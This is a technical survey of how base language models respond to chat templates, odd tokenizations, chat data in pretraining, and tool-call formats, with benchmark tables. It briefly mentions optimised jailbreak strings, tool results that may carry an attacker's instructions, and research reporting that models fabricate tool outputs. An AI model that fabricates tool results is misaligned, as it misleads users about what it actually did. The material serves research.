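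Researchers have used optimisation to find strings of apparent gibberish that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model would treat such a string as evidence of a more compliant assistant. They suggest that these strings exploit "bugs" in the network, which then portrays the assistant badly, much as a drunk author would write a character badly. This is plausible, but it makes the account less useful for prediction. If a strange template ruins a base model's output, the template may have shifted the model's predictions towards another kind of document or it may have disrupted the computation, and it is often impossible to tell which from the output alone.

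### Five things that base models do

Sometimes the model answers the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 685 billion parameters, on mathematics questions. (This team is unrelated to the Liu and colleagues who measured near-zero embeddings.) With a plain-text template, the model began one reply with "To solve this problem, let's start by defining the variables". Another reply broke off for an "awkward silence" and then started again, which is consistent with the model having learned from text people post online.

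Without a template, the same model often extended the question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues distinguish direct answers from text that continues or expands on the question, and DeepSeek-V3-Base gave the fewest direct answers of the six models they tested.

Base models often repeat part of the prompt. Asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4, one base model repeated 17 consecutive words of the question before starting the solution. Exact repetition becomes the natural continuation if earlier lines of the prompt consist of a phrase and its copy, as in Land and Bartolo's test for undertrained tokens.

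A base model can also write both sides of the dialogue. This is a nuisance for anyone who wants a single answer, but *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes use of it. Base models receive a transcript with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" that ends right after a final "User:", and they write what the human would say next, without any instructions. For Reddit discussions, the labels are user names in square brackets, with a special form for the person who started the thread. For a collection of service dialogues, the labels are "USER" and "SYSTEM", where "SYSTEM" is the service replying to the customer. In a chat template, the same word usually marks the developer's opening directions, so a base model has to work out from the surrounding text which meaning applies.

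Finally, the model may imitate the markup. The reply about multiples of 3 reached the correct result, 492, then printed it twice in a row with an answer tag beside it. The same reply also repeated the prompt, so these outcomes can overlap. A score that records only whether the model answered would miss the repeated prompt and the copied markup.

### Six base models and three templates

Liu and colleagues wanted to know which base models are a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which here means training that rewards correct answers. DeepSeek had applied it directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base to produce a reasoning model called R1-Zero. A base model that only extends questions never earns a reward and can't improve, so the prompt has to get it to answer.

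They tested three Qwen2.5 models (a general one with 7 billion parameters and two Math versions with 1.5 and 7 billion), Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3-Base and the much smaller DeepSeek-Math-7B. The test used 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each question came in three forms:

- The R1 template, from DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero, is ordinary text. It opens with a description of a conversation in which the user asks a question and the assistant first thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. The question follows after "User:", and the prompt ends with "Assistant:" and an opening tag for the thinking.
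- The Qwen template is ChatML. Its system message tells the model to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box, which is a standard command in mathematical typesetting.
- With no template, the model gets the bare question.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply tried to answer the question, however badly. Off-topic text and random talk counted as not answering.

All three Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, attempting to answer 100% of the time. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions least often, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is close to a pure base model. By this measure, the Qwen2.5 base models already behave like chat models when given a bare question.

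A model can attempt an answer and get it wrong, so Liu and colleagues scored the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500. They always took the most probable next token and limited each response to 3,000 tokens. They also tried the traditional way of prompting a base model, with four solved examples before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

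| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five sets | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The 7B model solves more than two thirds of MATH-500 from the bare question and nothing with the R1 template. (Its score for AIME 2024, one of the other sets, appears in the paper as 0.2 without a template. This must be a slip for 20.0, because the set has only 30 problems and the average of 38.2 comes out right only with 20.0.)

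Standard software passes ChatML markers to Qwen models as control tokens, so for those models the R1 template row is the one that tests markup in ordinary text. Llama 3.1 receives the same ChatML markers as ordinary characters, which means the ChatML label in the experiment covers two different inputs. The same complication arises when researchers give a Gemma or Qwen base model its own chat template.

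The templates differ in wording as well as markup. The R1 template adds a description of the task and the Qwen template adds an instruction, while the bare question has neither. The experiment therefore measures the effect of each template as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the delimiters from the effect of the added sentences.

### Why one template helps Llama and ruins Qwen

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a bare question already makes the models assign nearly all the probability to documents in which a solution follows. A template can't add much to that, and it makes the prompt look less like the documents in which the models learned to solve problems. Llama and DeepSeek models assign a lot of probability to documents in which no answer follows a bare question, so a template describing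 a helpful conversation can make an answer more likely.

The same reasoning could explain why four solved examples did worse than none. If the model is already predicting the right kind of document, a string of unrelated problems mostly adds unnatural transitions. Xie and colleagues also found that, in some settings of their small artificial dataset, a prompt with no examples did better than one with a few.

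Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the explanation, though they ran it for a different purpose. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra training on mathematical web text averaged 6.0% on the five sets. They trained it further on questions joined to their answers, the kind of text they suspected was in Qwen's data, and its average fell to 0.14%. After reinforcement learning with the R1 template, it reached 20.7%, compared with 14.8% for the version without the joined text. If the scores before reinforcement learning also used the R1 template, as seems likely, the joined text made a Llama model better at mathematics but almost unable to show it in this format. That would reproduce Qwen's collapse in a model whose extra training data are known.

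A template changes none of the model's parameters, so it can only keep the model's ability from showing. Liu and colleagues instead write that templates destroy the ability and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it, but their own training runs fit the first reading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompts. The runs started from very different scores, but all reached an average of about 40% when the training questions were suitable. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of easy questions left the model with a lower score. With the Qwen template, grade-school problems gave the best result of all, presumably because the model needed practice with the format more than new mathematics.

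None of this explains a score of zero. The R1 template says in plain English that the assistant will solve the problem, so under the document-type account it should be a strong cue to answer. The account also doesn't explain why the 7B model fails completely while the 1.5B model still solves a fifth of MATH-500. Scoring may account for part of the loss. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* that results can depend heavily on where the scoring software looks for the final answer. The Qwen team's software, for example, looks first for a boxed answer, while the R1 template asks for answer tags. But if scoring were the only cause, the 1.5B model should have suffered just as badly.

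Hu and colleagues also tested the effect on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger and more general model. They compared the bare question with two ChatML templates. One template puts the instruction about the boxed answer in the system message, and the other puts it after the question.

| Prompt | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 70.1 | 16.8 | 34.9 |
| ChatML, instruction after the question | 46.8 | 4.7 | 34.9 |
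| ChatML, instruction in the system message | 41.7 | 5.8 | 32.3 |

The loss on mathematics is large, and it isn't limited to small models or to those that specialise in mathematics. The templates lowered the MATH-500 score by 23 and 28 points. For comparison, when Hu and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the output less random, the score for bare MATH-500 questions rose by 5 points.

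Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, hardly changed with the template. A list of lettered options already shows what kind of text should come next, so adding a template may have little effect. Qwen's joined questions and answers may also have been mostly mathematical. Either way, a template can halve the score on one benchmark and barely change it on another, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to how well a base model handles a format.

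A template that helps a base model answer questions may still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that complex prompts often made this training unstable for base models that are weak at following instructions. The project used simpler prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest Qwen2.5 models and an early Mistral model. Yet Llama-3.1-8B answered more questions with the long R1 template than without it. The two findings are compatible because a template can lead a model to answer without getting it to put its reasoning and its answer in the prescribed places.

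### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave several models normal text split into tokens in unusual ways. A typical model's vocabulary contains " cat" as one token, but also the pieces "c", "a" and "t". The tokenizer always splits the word the same way, so the model has practically never received " cat" letter by letter. Every token in an unusual split still has a trained vector, and only the sequence is new, as with a template in ordinary text.

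Chat models performed surprisingly well when the words in their prompts were split up, though finer splits generally lowered performance more. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the prompt's words were split at random and 90.8% when they were split into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

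Some unfamiliar ways of dividing text into tokens even worked better than the one the model was trained on. Llama's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, the chat model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Two base models, from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, failed when Zheng and colleagues put each request into a plain layout with "Question:" and "Answer:" and split it into characters. The better of the two scored only 0.317 on spelling, measured as the share of words in the reply that are among the 10,000 most common English words. When someone who likes to have guests asked for a recipe, a base model replied, "I aam glade tio hear". Despite the misspellings, this is a sensible way to begin an answer, so the model had evidently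 understood part of the request.

Two small tests support that impression. In the first, the models had to repeat a word split into single characters, correcting any typos. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 90.8% of the words right and the chat version 92.0%. In the second, the models saw a correctly spelled word split into single characters next to a misspelled word in normal tokens, and had to pick the misspelling. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the chat version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

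Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognise the words but treat the odd splitting as bad spelling. The base model then continues in the same style, because badly spelled questions usually appear on pages with badly spelled answers, whereas the chat model has learned to write fluently whatever the request looks like. Near-chance results are weak evidence of what a model recognises, since a model that can't do the task would also score 50%. But the explanation fits the garbled replies well, which supports the document-type account.

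### What the template contributes

To find out where the chat models' robustness comes from, Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on requests with matching replies and varied one feature at a time. With a normal chat template, the trained model scored 0.786 for spelling when its prompts were split into single characters. It remained robust when the training loss covered the request as well as the reply, so which tokens count towards the loss does not explain the difference from pre-training. It also remained robust when "Question:" and "Answer:" replaced the chat template.

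Removing the template and joining each request directly to its reply lowered the spelling score to 0.0698. The reverse test put a chat template around text that isn't a conversation. Each reply was cut in two, with the first part labelled as the user's message and the second as the assistant's. Training on these examples gave a spelling score of only 0.181. The model needs both a visible boundary and training examples in which the text after the boundary comes from a different speaker.

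Zheng and colleagues' result with "Question:" and "Answer:" shows that ordinary words can mark the boundary, although they describe it in one place as a special token. But the untrained base models received the same words in the earlier test and still produced garbled text. These labels are surely common in pre-training data, so familiarity with them was not enough. In ordinary documents, the person who writes the question often writes the answer too, so a model trained on such documents is likely to carry the question's style into the answer. Training on conversations teaches the model that the style may change at the boundary.

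Any plain-text template can lead a base model to answer, but it does much less to stop the model from copying the prompt's style. If the user's message is careless, hostile or full of strange symbols, a base model is more likely than a chat model to reply in the same style, even after a clear "Assistant:" label. Unfamiliar markup is part of that style, which would explain replies that contain more of it.

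### From split words to chat markup

The results on split words suggest that base models can make sense of some new token sequences. Llama-3.1-8B could assemble a word from pieces it had almost never seen in that order. It should therefore also be able to read a spelled-out chat marker as a bracket, a vertical bar and a word such as "assistant", and recognise it as some kind of markup.

Unusual splits also occur in plain-text templates by accident. If a prompt ends with "Assistant:" and a space, that space becomes a separate token instead of part of the next word, and the model has to begin its reply with a word that lacks its usual space. This is an example of what Zheng and colleagues call the partial token problem, in which a model gives the right continuation an unexpectedly low probability when the prompt ends partway through a token. They note that the problem still affects leading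 models. DeepSeek tried to reduce it for punctuation by training with some multi-punctuation tokens randomly split. Ending the prompt at the colon, as the experiments on simulated users did, is a simple way to avoid the stray space.

The comparison between split words and chat markup has limits, however. When a word is split into single characters, the model only has to recover the meaning it learned from the normal token. A marker that never occurred in training has no such meaning. The model can recognise the word "assistant" inside it, but it must use the rest of the prompt to infer the convention that one speaker stops there and another starts.

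A chat template also alters much less of the prompt than Zheng and colleagues did. They split every word of the request, so the whole prompt looked misspelled, whereas a template adds perhaps a dozen odd tokens to an otherwise normal message. The template is therefore much less likely to make the model stop writing normal English. It is more likely to disrupt the structure of the reply, including who is speaking, where the answer begins and whether it ends, which a spelling score would not detect.

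The comparison fails altogether when the tokenizer turns the marker into a single untrained control token, which leaves the model no characters to read.

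## How chat formats enter the training of base models

A control token remains untrained, and a template written in ordinary text remains new to a base model, only if no training document contains it. Little chat markup was available to train on before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, chat formats have entered the training data of base models through conversations posted online, code and guides that quote templates, text written by chat models, and instruction data that developers add on purpose.

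### Chatbot text on the web

People have posted ChatGPT's answers on forums and blogs since its release, so training data drawn from recent web pages probably includes many conversations with an AI assistant. The number is hard to measure, but *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) provides indirect evidence from scientific abstracts. The frequency of "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, and twenty other words typical of ChatGPT also became much more common. But abstracts aren't conversations, and some of the rise may come from people who adopted these words in their own writing.

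Base models learn the assistant's role much better than its template from posted conversations. Someone who copies a chat from ChatGPT's website gets the messages but not the control tokens, which the site doesn't display. The copy might label the speakers with names typed in by hand, or leave them unlabeled. A base model can learn from such pages that an AI assistant is polite and often uses bulleted lists, without seeing a turn marker. Turn markers enter the training data mostly through tutorials and source code.

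A capable model can combine the two. In informal tests, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base received a ChatML user turn that asked how to make a quick buck. It opened an assistant turn, wrote a list of suggestions and closed the turn with the right marker. DeepSeek's own chat template uses different markers, so the model presumably knew ChatML from web pages or from data made for other models. However, the prompt already contained both markers, so the word "assistant" was the only part of the format the model had to supply. When given Python code that called another company's chatbot, the model could also continue the code and print a plausible reply. It often confused the user with the chatbot until a comment in the code explained who was speaking. The tester picked each example from two to ten attempts, so the examples don't show how often the model gets this right.

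### Text written by chat models

Developers also use chat models to write training text. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states that earlier Qwen models filtered the pre-training data for Qwen2 and wrote some of it. Olmo 3's developers had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions with answers, and used 5.9 billion tokens of the result.

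Poolside gives the clearest figures for pre-training. About 13% of the training mix for Laguna XS.2 is synthetic, and one of the methods used to produce it generates multi-turn conversations about code and error messages. A separate breakdown lists 1.4% of the mix as "instruction-like". The model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, so that share is roughly 420 billion tokens, seven times the 60 billion used in mid-training. Laguna's turn markers stayed untrained until mid-training, so all this text must have used some other layout. The model had already learned from examples of answered requests before it was trained on its chat template.

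### Instruction data added on purpose

Qwen2's pre-training also included what Yang and colleagues call "high-quality multi-task instruction data". They write that earlier Qwen models had it too, and that it is meant to improve instruction following and learning from examples in the prompt. They don't say how much of it there was or how it was formatted. Its inclusion makes it more plausible that Qwen2.5's developers trained on questions joined directly to answers, as Liu and colleagues suspected from the model's high scores on bare questions, but it doesn't confirm that the text was joined this way. The Qwen2 report describes its base models as "unaligned to human preferences", which can be true even of a model trained on a great many instructions with good answers.

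Instruction data tends to raise benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to include it. ByteDance's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* reports that adding synthetic instruction data to pre-training improved results on most benchmarks. ByteDance released the 36-billion-parameter base model both with and without this data, because the data could distort research on later training. The default version, called Base, includes the data, and the other version has a suffix in its name.

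*Olmo 3* compares runs of the 100-billion-token mid-training stage with and without instructions and reasoning traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same, and reports a similar gain. Including this data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and scores did not fall in any group of benchmarks. The next table adds up the sources in the final mix.

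| Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 | high-quality pages from the pre-training crawl |
| Code | 20.0 | educational code, rewritten Python |
| Mathematics | 19.2 | new problems with solutions, some discussed in conversational English |
| Questions with answers | 13.9 | Reddit flashcards, reading comprehension on Wikipedia passages |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | step-by-step solutions written by several companies' models |
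| Instructions with answers | 6.1 | Tülu 3 (1.1 billion), Flan (5.0 billion) |

The instruction row covers only part of the chat-like data in this stage. The instruction data, question sets and reasoning traces total 28 billion tokens in which an answer or a solution follows some kind of request. Tülu 3 is a set of conversations made for training assistants, while Flan consists of older benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. The *Olmo 3* table marks about 57% of the whole mix as synthetic.

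Whether a released "base" model has been through mid-training depends partly on how its developer defines the terms. *Olmo 3* counts mid-training as part of making the base model, whereas Poolside counts it as the first stage of post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, often with data that includes text formatted as instructions.

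Some models learn a chat format from the first training step. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts ordinary documents into instructions with answers, about three per document, and trains models with 1.8 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens of this data. Every example has the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:" in ordinary text. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) instead uses control tokens to mark the turns in about 1.5 billion tokens of dialogue, and trains very small models on it from scratch with plain next-token prediction. These are base models by the usual definition, even though all their training data is in a chat template.

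### Olmo 3's test of chat tokens

Olmo 3's developers tested three layouts for the Tülu 3 conversations in short training runs on an already pre-trained model. The first used the ChatML markers as special tokens. The second kept the chat template but replaced those tokens with ordinary text. The third had no chat markup. They scored each resulting model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CruxEval, a set of questions about the inputs and outputs of short Python functions.

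| Layout of the conversations | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No chat markup | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The model trained with special tokens consistently wrote those tokens in its output. *Olmo 3* attributes most of the lost points to answer parsing, in which the scoring program searches the output for the final answer. A program that expects a number at the end of the text can fail if the model writes a turn marker after the number or opens another turn. A score of exactly zero is therefore a sign of a broken measurement, and nobody can tell from these scores how much arithmetic ability the model lost, if any.

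The developers conclude that the template itself did little harm, since the version in ordinary text lost only about three points on each benchmark. They blame the novelty of the special tokens, which the model had not seen in pre-training. The scores support the first conclusion better than the second. Showing that novelty is the cause would require another run with special tokens that had been in the data from the start, and *Olmo 3* doesn't report one. A model trained on conversations in which every message ends with a marker will learn to write that marker whether or not the token is new. The version in ordinary text should have taught the model to write its marks too. Perhaps the model wrote them less often, or the scoring program handled them better, but *Olmo 3* doesn't report how often the model wrote either kind of marker.

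Whatever the cause, the developers didn't want a base model that writes chat tokens unprompted, so they left those tokens for assistant training. They also dropped the template and joined the messages with blank lines, the layout that scored highest on both benchmarks. The experiment also shows that a short run can undo the strong training against an unused token, since the model went from almost never writing the chat tokens to writing them all the time.

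### Training on the template before assistant training

Other developers want the model to learn its template early. Poolside included Laguna's special tokens in mid-training, where about 40% of the budget went to logic and reasoning, 30% to coding and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and 30% to general chat. The next stage was assistant training in the same format, so a mid-trained model that writes turn markers behaves as Poolside needs.

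Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, use the template to teach safety before assistant training begins. They argue that handling a harmful request takes the same skills as solving an ordinary task, namely working out what the user wants, recalling relevant facts and considering the consequences. They started from about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model itself wrote a short reference document under seven fixed headings, then its reasoning and an answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rejected poor attempts.

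The reasoning and answers in the training data are formatted with Qwen3's ChatML template, each with one of 20 differently worded system messages, the user's prompt and an assistant turn. The reference documents are plain text. The whole set has about 367,000 records and 200 million tokens, far smaller than those of Olmo 3 or Laguna.

The loss covers every token, including the system message and the user's turn, as in pre-training. In the later assistant training, Zhao and colleagues count only the assistant's tokens. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies this restriction already in mid-training, on 100 billion tokens of instructions with responses, after 210 billion tokens of pre-training. When the loss covers only responses, the model still learns useful input vectors for the markers around the user's turn, because they help to predict the response. But it isn't trained to write those markers,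 so it may be able to read a template that it can't reproduce.

Zhao and colleagues measured safety by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. The last two columns show the rate after assistant training on about 10,000 examples with no safety data, first for the original base model and then for the mid-trained one.

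| Model | Base | After safety mid-training | Base, then assistant training | Mid-trained, then assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 5.1 |

The safety gain also persisted after reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4B models either with rewards for general tasks only or with a mix that included safety rewards. Without the safety rewards, the original model scored 13.2 points lower on safety, and the mid-trained model scored 1.4 points lower.

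General ability also rose, from 29.8% to 58.6% for the smallest model and from 70.3% to 77.1% for the largest. Part of that gain probably comes from training on the format. All the benchmarks used the standard system message from the assistant-training data, which closely resembles the ones in mid-training. The model used for comparison may not have been trained on anything similar, and ChatML alone can lower a Qwen base model's mathematics score by more than 20 points.

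Practice with the format doesn't explain the safety gain as easily. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the amount of data fixed. The attack success rate stayed high when all the prompts were harmless, so learning the template does not by itself make a model refuse harmful requests. Using only unsafe prompts reduced the rate to zero, but the model also refused many harmless requests.

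They also used the same reasoning data for ordinary assistant training of Qwen3-4B. The attack success rate was 22.8%, compared with 7.5% when they used the data for mid-training, and they attribute the lower rate to training at the earlier stage. But their two stages also differ in which tokens count towards the loss and in whether several records share one training sequence, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

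### Finding out whether a model has seen a format

A researcher can combine several checks to find out whether a particular template appeared in a base model's training data. If the template has control tokens, the researcher needs to do the last three checks twice, once with the real token IDs and once with the markers spelled out as ordinary text.

It makes sense to start with the developer's documentation, which can show that a format was included on purpose, as it does for Olmo 3. The data's cutoff date also limits which formats could have come from the web. If the documentation doesn't mention a format, that is little evidence that the format was absent from the training data. Even documentation that discloses instruction data may leave out its format. For example, the Qwen2 report confirms that instruction data was included, but not what markup surrounded it.

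If the training data are public, one can search them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that matches a model's output against its complete training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages. The tool takes only seconds because its index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other. It suits templates poorly because it doesn't accept matches that run across a line break, but its underlying search engine, infini-gram, can count any string, including a turn marker.

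If a search of the training data finds no matches for a chat marker, that is about the best evidence that the marker is absent, although it covers only that exact spelling. If there are matches, someone has to read a sample to tell real conversations from tutorials. The index also has its own tokenizer, so it can't show whether the training software turned the markers into control tokens. Nor does a match prove that the document caused the model's behaviour, as OLMoTrace warns. This check isn't possible for Llama and Qwen models, because their training data are not public.

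The length of a control token's input vector can show whether the token itself was trained, but no single threshold works for every model. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* finds about 936 unusually short vectors in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and concludes that training probably never updated them. They belong to reserved special tokens and to some bytes, at least one of which never occurs in valid text. Yet their typical length is about 2, several times that of a well-trained vector in OLMoE. A vector should therefore be compared with rows of the same embedding table that are certainly unused. Qwen2 has such rows because its table has more rows than its vocabulary has tokens.

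The check for whether a token's vector was trained may need adjusting even within one model family. Qwen2's two smallest models use one table for input and output, so a vector's length is uninformative and the check has to use its direction instead. The larger models have separate tables. A trained vector shows only that the token occurred somewhere in the training data. Land and Bartolo found trained mask tokens in base models, probably because they were quoted in code. The check also can't detect a template written in ordinary text.

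For that, one can measure whether the model makes use of the template's structure. Take a few hundred short questions with replies, and put each into the correct template and into a scrambled one, with the same markers in the wrong places. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the tokens of the reply, the benefit of the correct order is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(r_t \mid \text{correct}, r_{<t}) - \log p(r_t \mid \text{scrambled}, r_{<t})\Big],$$

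which is the loss on the scrambled version minus the loss on the correct one. A positive $\Delta$ is not enough, because any sensible arrangement of brackets around "user" and "assistant" may help a model that reads English. The same measurement on an invented template with the same structure gives a baseline $\Delta_0$, and the evidence of exposure is the difference $\Delta - \Delta_0$. Single exchanges work best, since a long conversation would teach the model the format along the way.

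The loss on the markers themselves also helps show whether a model was trained on the template. An untrained control token typically has a probability of about $10^{-7}$, which gives a loss of about 16, while a marker that the model has learned to predict has a loss well under 1. A high loss is ambiguous, because a model trained only on responses may have learned to interpret the user's markers but not to predict them. A low loss could come from training on either conversations or quotations of the template.

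Free continuation can help with that last question. The researcher prompts the model with only the opening of a template, such as the turn-start marker, the word "user" and a line break, and collects a few hundred continuations. The prompt must not contain the marker that ends a turn, because base models readily copy markup. If the model writes a question, ends the turn with the correct marker and opens an assistant turn, it has almost certainly seen the template, since it would be very unlikely to produce the exact marker by chance. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the template, because it may have learned the markers only as input. The content of the continuations is often the most useful part. A model that learned the template from conversations should go on to answer the question, perhaps even with a refusal, while one that learned it from tutorials may well close the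 quotation mark and continue with code.

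## Tool-call formats

A base model can give a sensible chat reply even if it follows the template imperfectly, but a tool call leaves less room for error because software has to parse it. The model must read a function's description, write a call in the exact syntax, stop so that the software can run the function, and treat the text that comes back as a result. If each step independently worked 90% of the time, a single call would succeed 66% of the time, and a task that needs five calls would succeed only 12% of the time. A base model can therefore score close to zero on a tool-use test while getting most of the steps right.

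### One weather query in two formats

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with the chat models made from them on tasks that need tools. The paper uses a plain-text layout written for the base models and illustrates it with a user's question about the weather in Palo Alto. The table shows this layout beside the one that *ACLArena* (2026) describes for Qwen3's chat models.

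| Step | Plain text | Qwen3's format |
|---|---|---|
| Read the description | Python signature of `get_weather`, with a docstring | JSON schema of `get_weather` in the system message |
| Write the call | `[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Palo Alto"}}]` in a fenced block | the same JSON object between an opening and a closing tool-call tag |
| Stop | the software cuts the text off after the block | the model emits the end-of-turn token |
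| Use the result | 21 degrees and sunny, under the heading "Tool Output" | the same data between two tool-response tags |

Base models can interpret tool descriptions partly because their training data includes source code, where function definitions are often followed by calls. They can infer, for example, that "Palo Alto" belongs in a parameter named `city`. In preliminary experiments, Oh and colleagues found that base models read tool descriptions best as Python signatures but write calls most reliably in JSON, so their layout mixes the two.

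Code offers much less practice in deciding whether to call a function at all. A chat model's decision depends heavily on the format. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied coding requests to Qwen3-8B, whose opening tool-call tag is a single special token. The model gave that token an average probability of 0.85 after a neutral request and 0.004 after a request to discuss or explore the code. Without instructions on how to format a call, it almost never made one. When the prompt included those instructions but described no tools, the probability approached 1 for both kinds of request. The chat model has evidently learned to associate this format with calling tools, which a base model new to the format has had no chance to do.

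A base model can easily write the brackets and quotation marks of a JSON tool call, but it may use the wrong keys, because JSON on the web uses many different keys and a parser may accept only one. An opening tag that is an untrained control token is a worse problem, because the model has learned almost never to write that token. It might spell the tag out in ordinary characters instead, which the parser may or may not accept. Poolside compared formatting errors in Laguna's tool calls and found that the tag's starting vector matters even during later training.

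A base model uses tool results fairly readily in plain text, because the prose that follows a program's output in ordinary documents usually agrees with it. The model doesn't learn from those documents that a tool result comes from outside and could be wrong or contain an attacker's instructions. If it wasn't trained on the tool-response tags, it can distinguish a result from something the user typed only by how the data looks.

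### Why stopping is hard

In a base model's training documents, the text rarely stops after a function call. A tutorial prints the call and then its output, both written by the same author. Pre-training counts the loss on the output lines too, so the model learns to write results itself. If nothing stops generation after the call for Palo Alto, a base model will probably write a "Tool Output" heading and a plausible temperature, then answer the user with that invented temperature.

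Oh and colleagues prevent this with stop strings, which end generation as soon as they appear in the output. Two are the headings for tool output and for the user's turn. The third is a line break followed by the fence that closes the call, in case the model repeats the same call until it runs out of space. They had to change the third string for Qwen3.5's base models, which often write a sentence before the call. When they did, the original string matched the opening fence and ended the turn before the call.

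Chat models also invent tool results when the software lets them keep writing after a call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models in a text format with the labels "Action:" and "Final Answer:" and no stop string. In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model gave a wrong answer and no tool had run, the model had written the action and the final answer in a single output, and the parser took the answer and ignored the action. Rates of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across the models. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this format and 93.5% in its native one, so a model's tendency to make up results can't be separated from the software around it.

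### What each repair fixes

Early work on tool use relied on ordinary text. ReAct (2022) prompted a model with worked examples that repeat a cycle of reasoning, action and observation. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) still uses a version of this think-before-act approach as a baseline. Toolformer (2023) instead trained a model on text containing tool calls.

Worked examples help most with syntax, because the model can copy their keys and brackets. They probably also make the model less likely to stop after a call, since every complete example shows a result directly after the call. A ReAct-style prompt therefore needs a stop string at the observation label, so that generation ends before the model writes the result itself. The stop string does not correct wrong arguments, such as the wrong city.

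Constrained decoding rules out all tokens that would break the required syntax at each position. The call is then certain to parse, but it can still name the wrong function. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test introduced by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025). For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid, accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points. A base model whose calls often fail to parse could benefit more. Constrained decoding can also make a model output an opening tag it was never trained on, but the tag's embedding, which then becomes part of the model's input, carries no learned meaning.

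### Base checkpoints on function-calling tests

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked base and chat models to name the right tool for requests from the BFCL benchmark. Three Gemma 3 base models named the right tool for 2% to 5% of requests, and the Llama 3.1 8B base model did so for 10%. The chat models they tested did so for 90% to 95%.

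Wu and colleagues averaged each model's hidden states over requests for the same tool, then checked which average was closest to the hidden state for a new request. This picked the right tool 75% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model, which wrote the right name only 3% of the time. But a small text encoder that saw only the request, without the list of tools, reached 81%, so the model's hidden state may reflect little more than the topic of the request, even when it matches the right tool.

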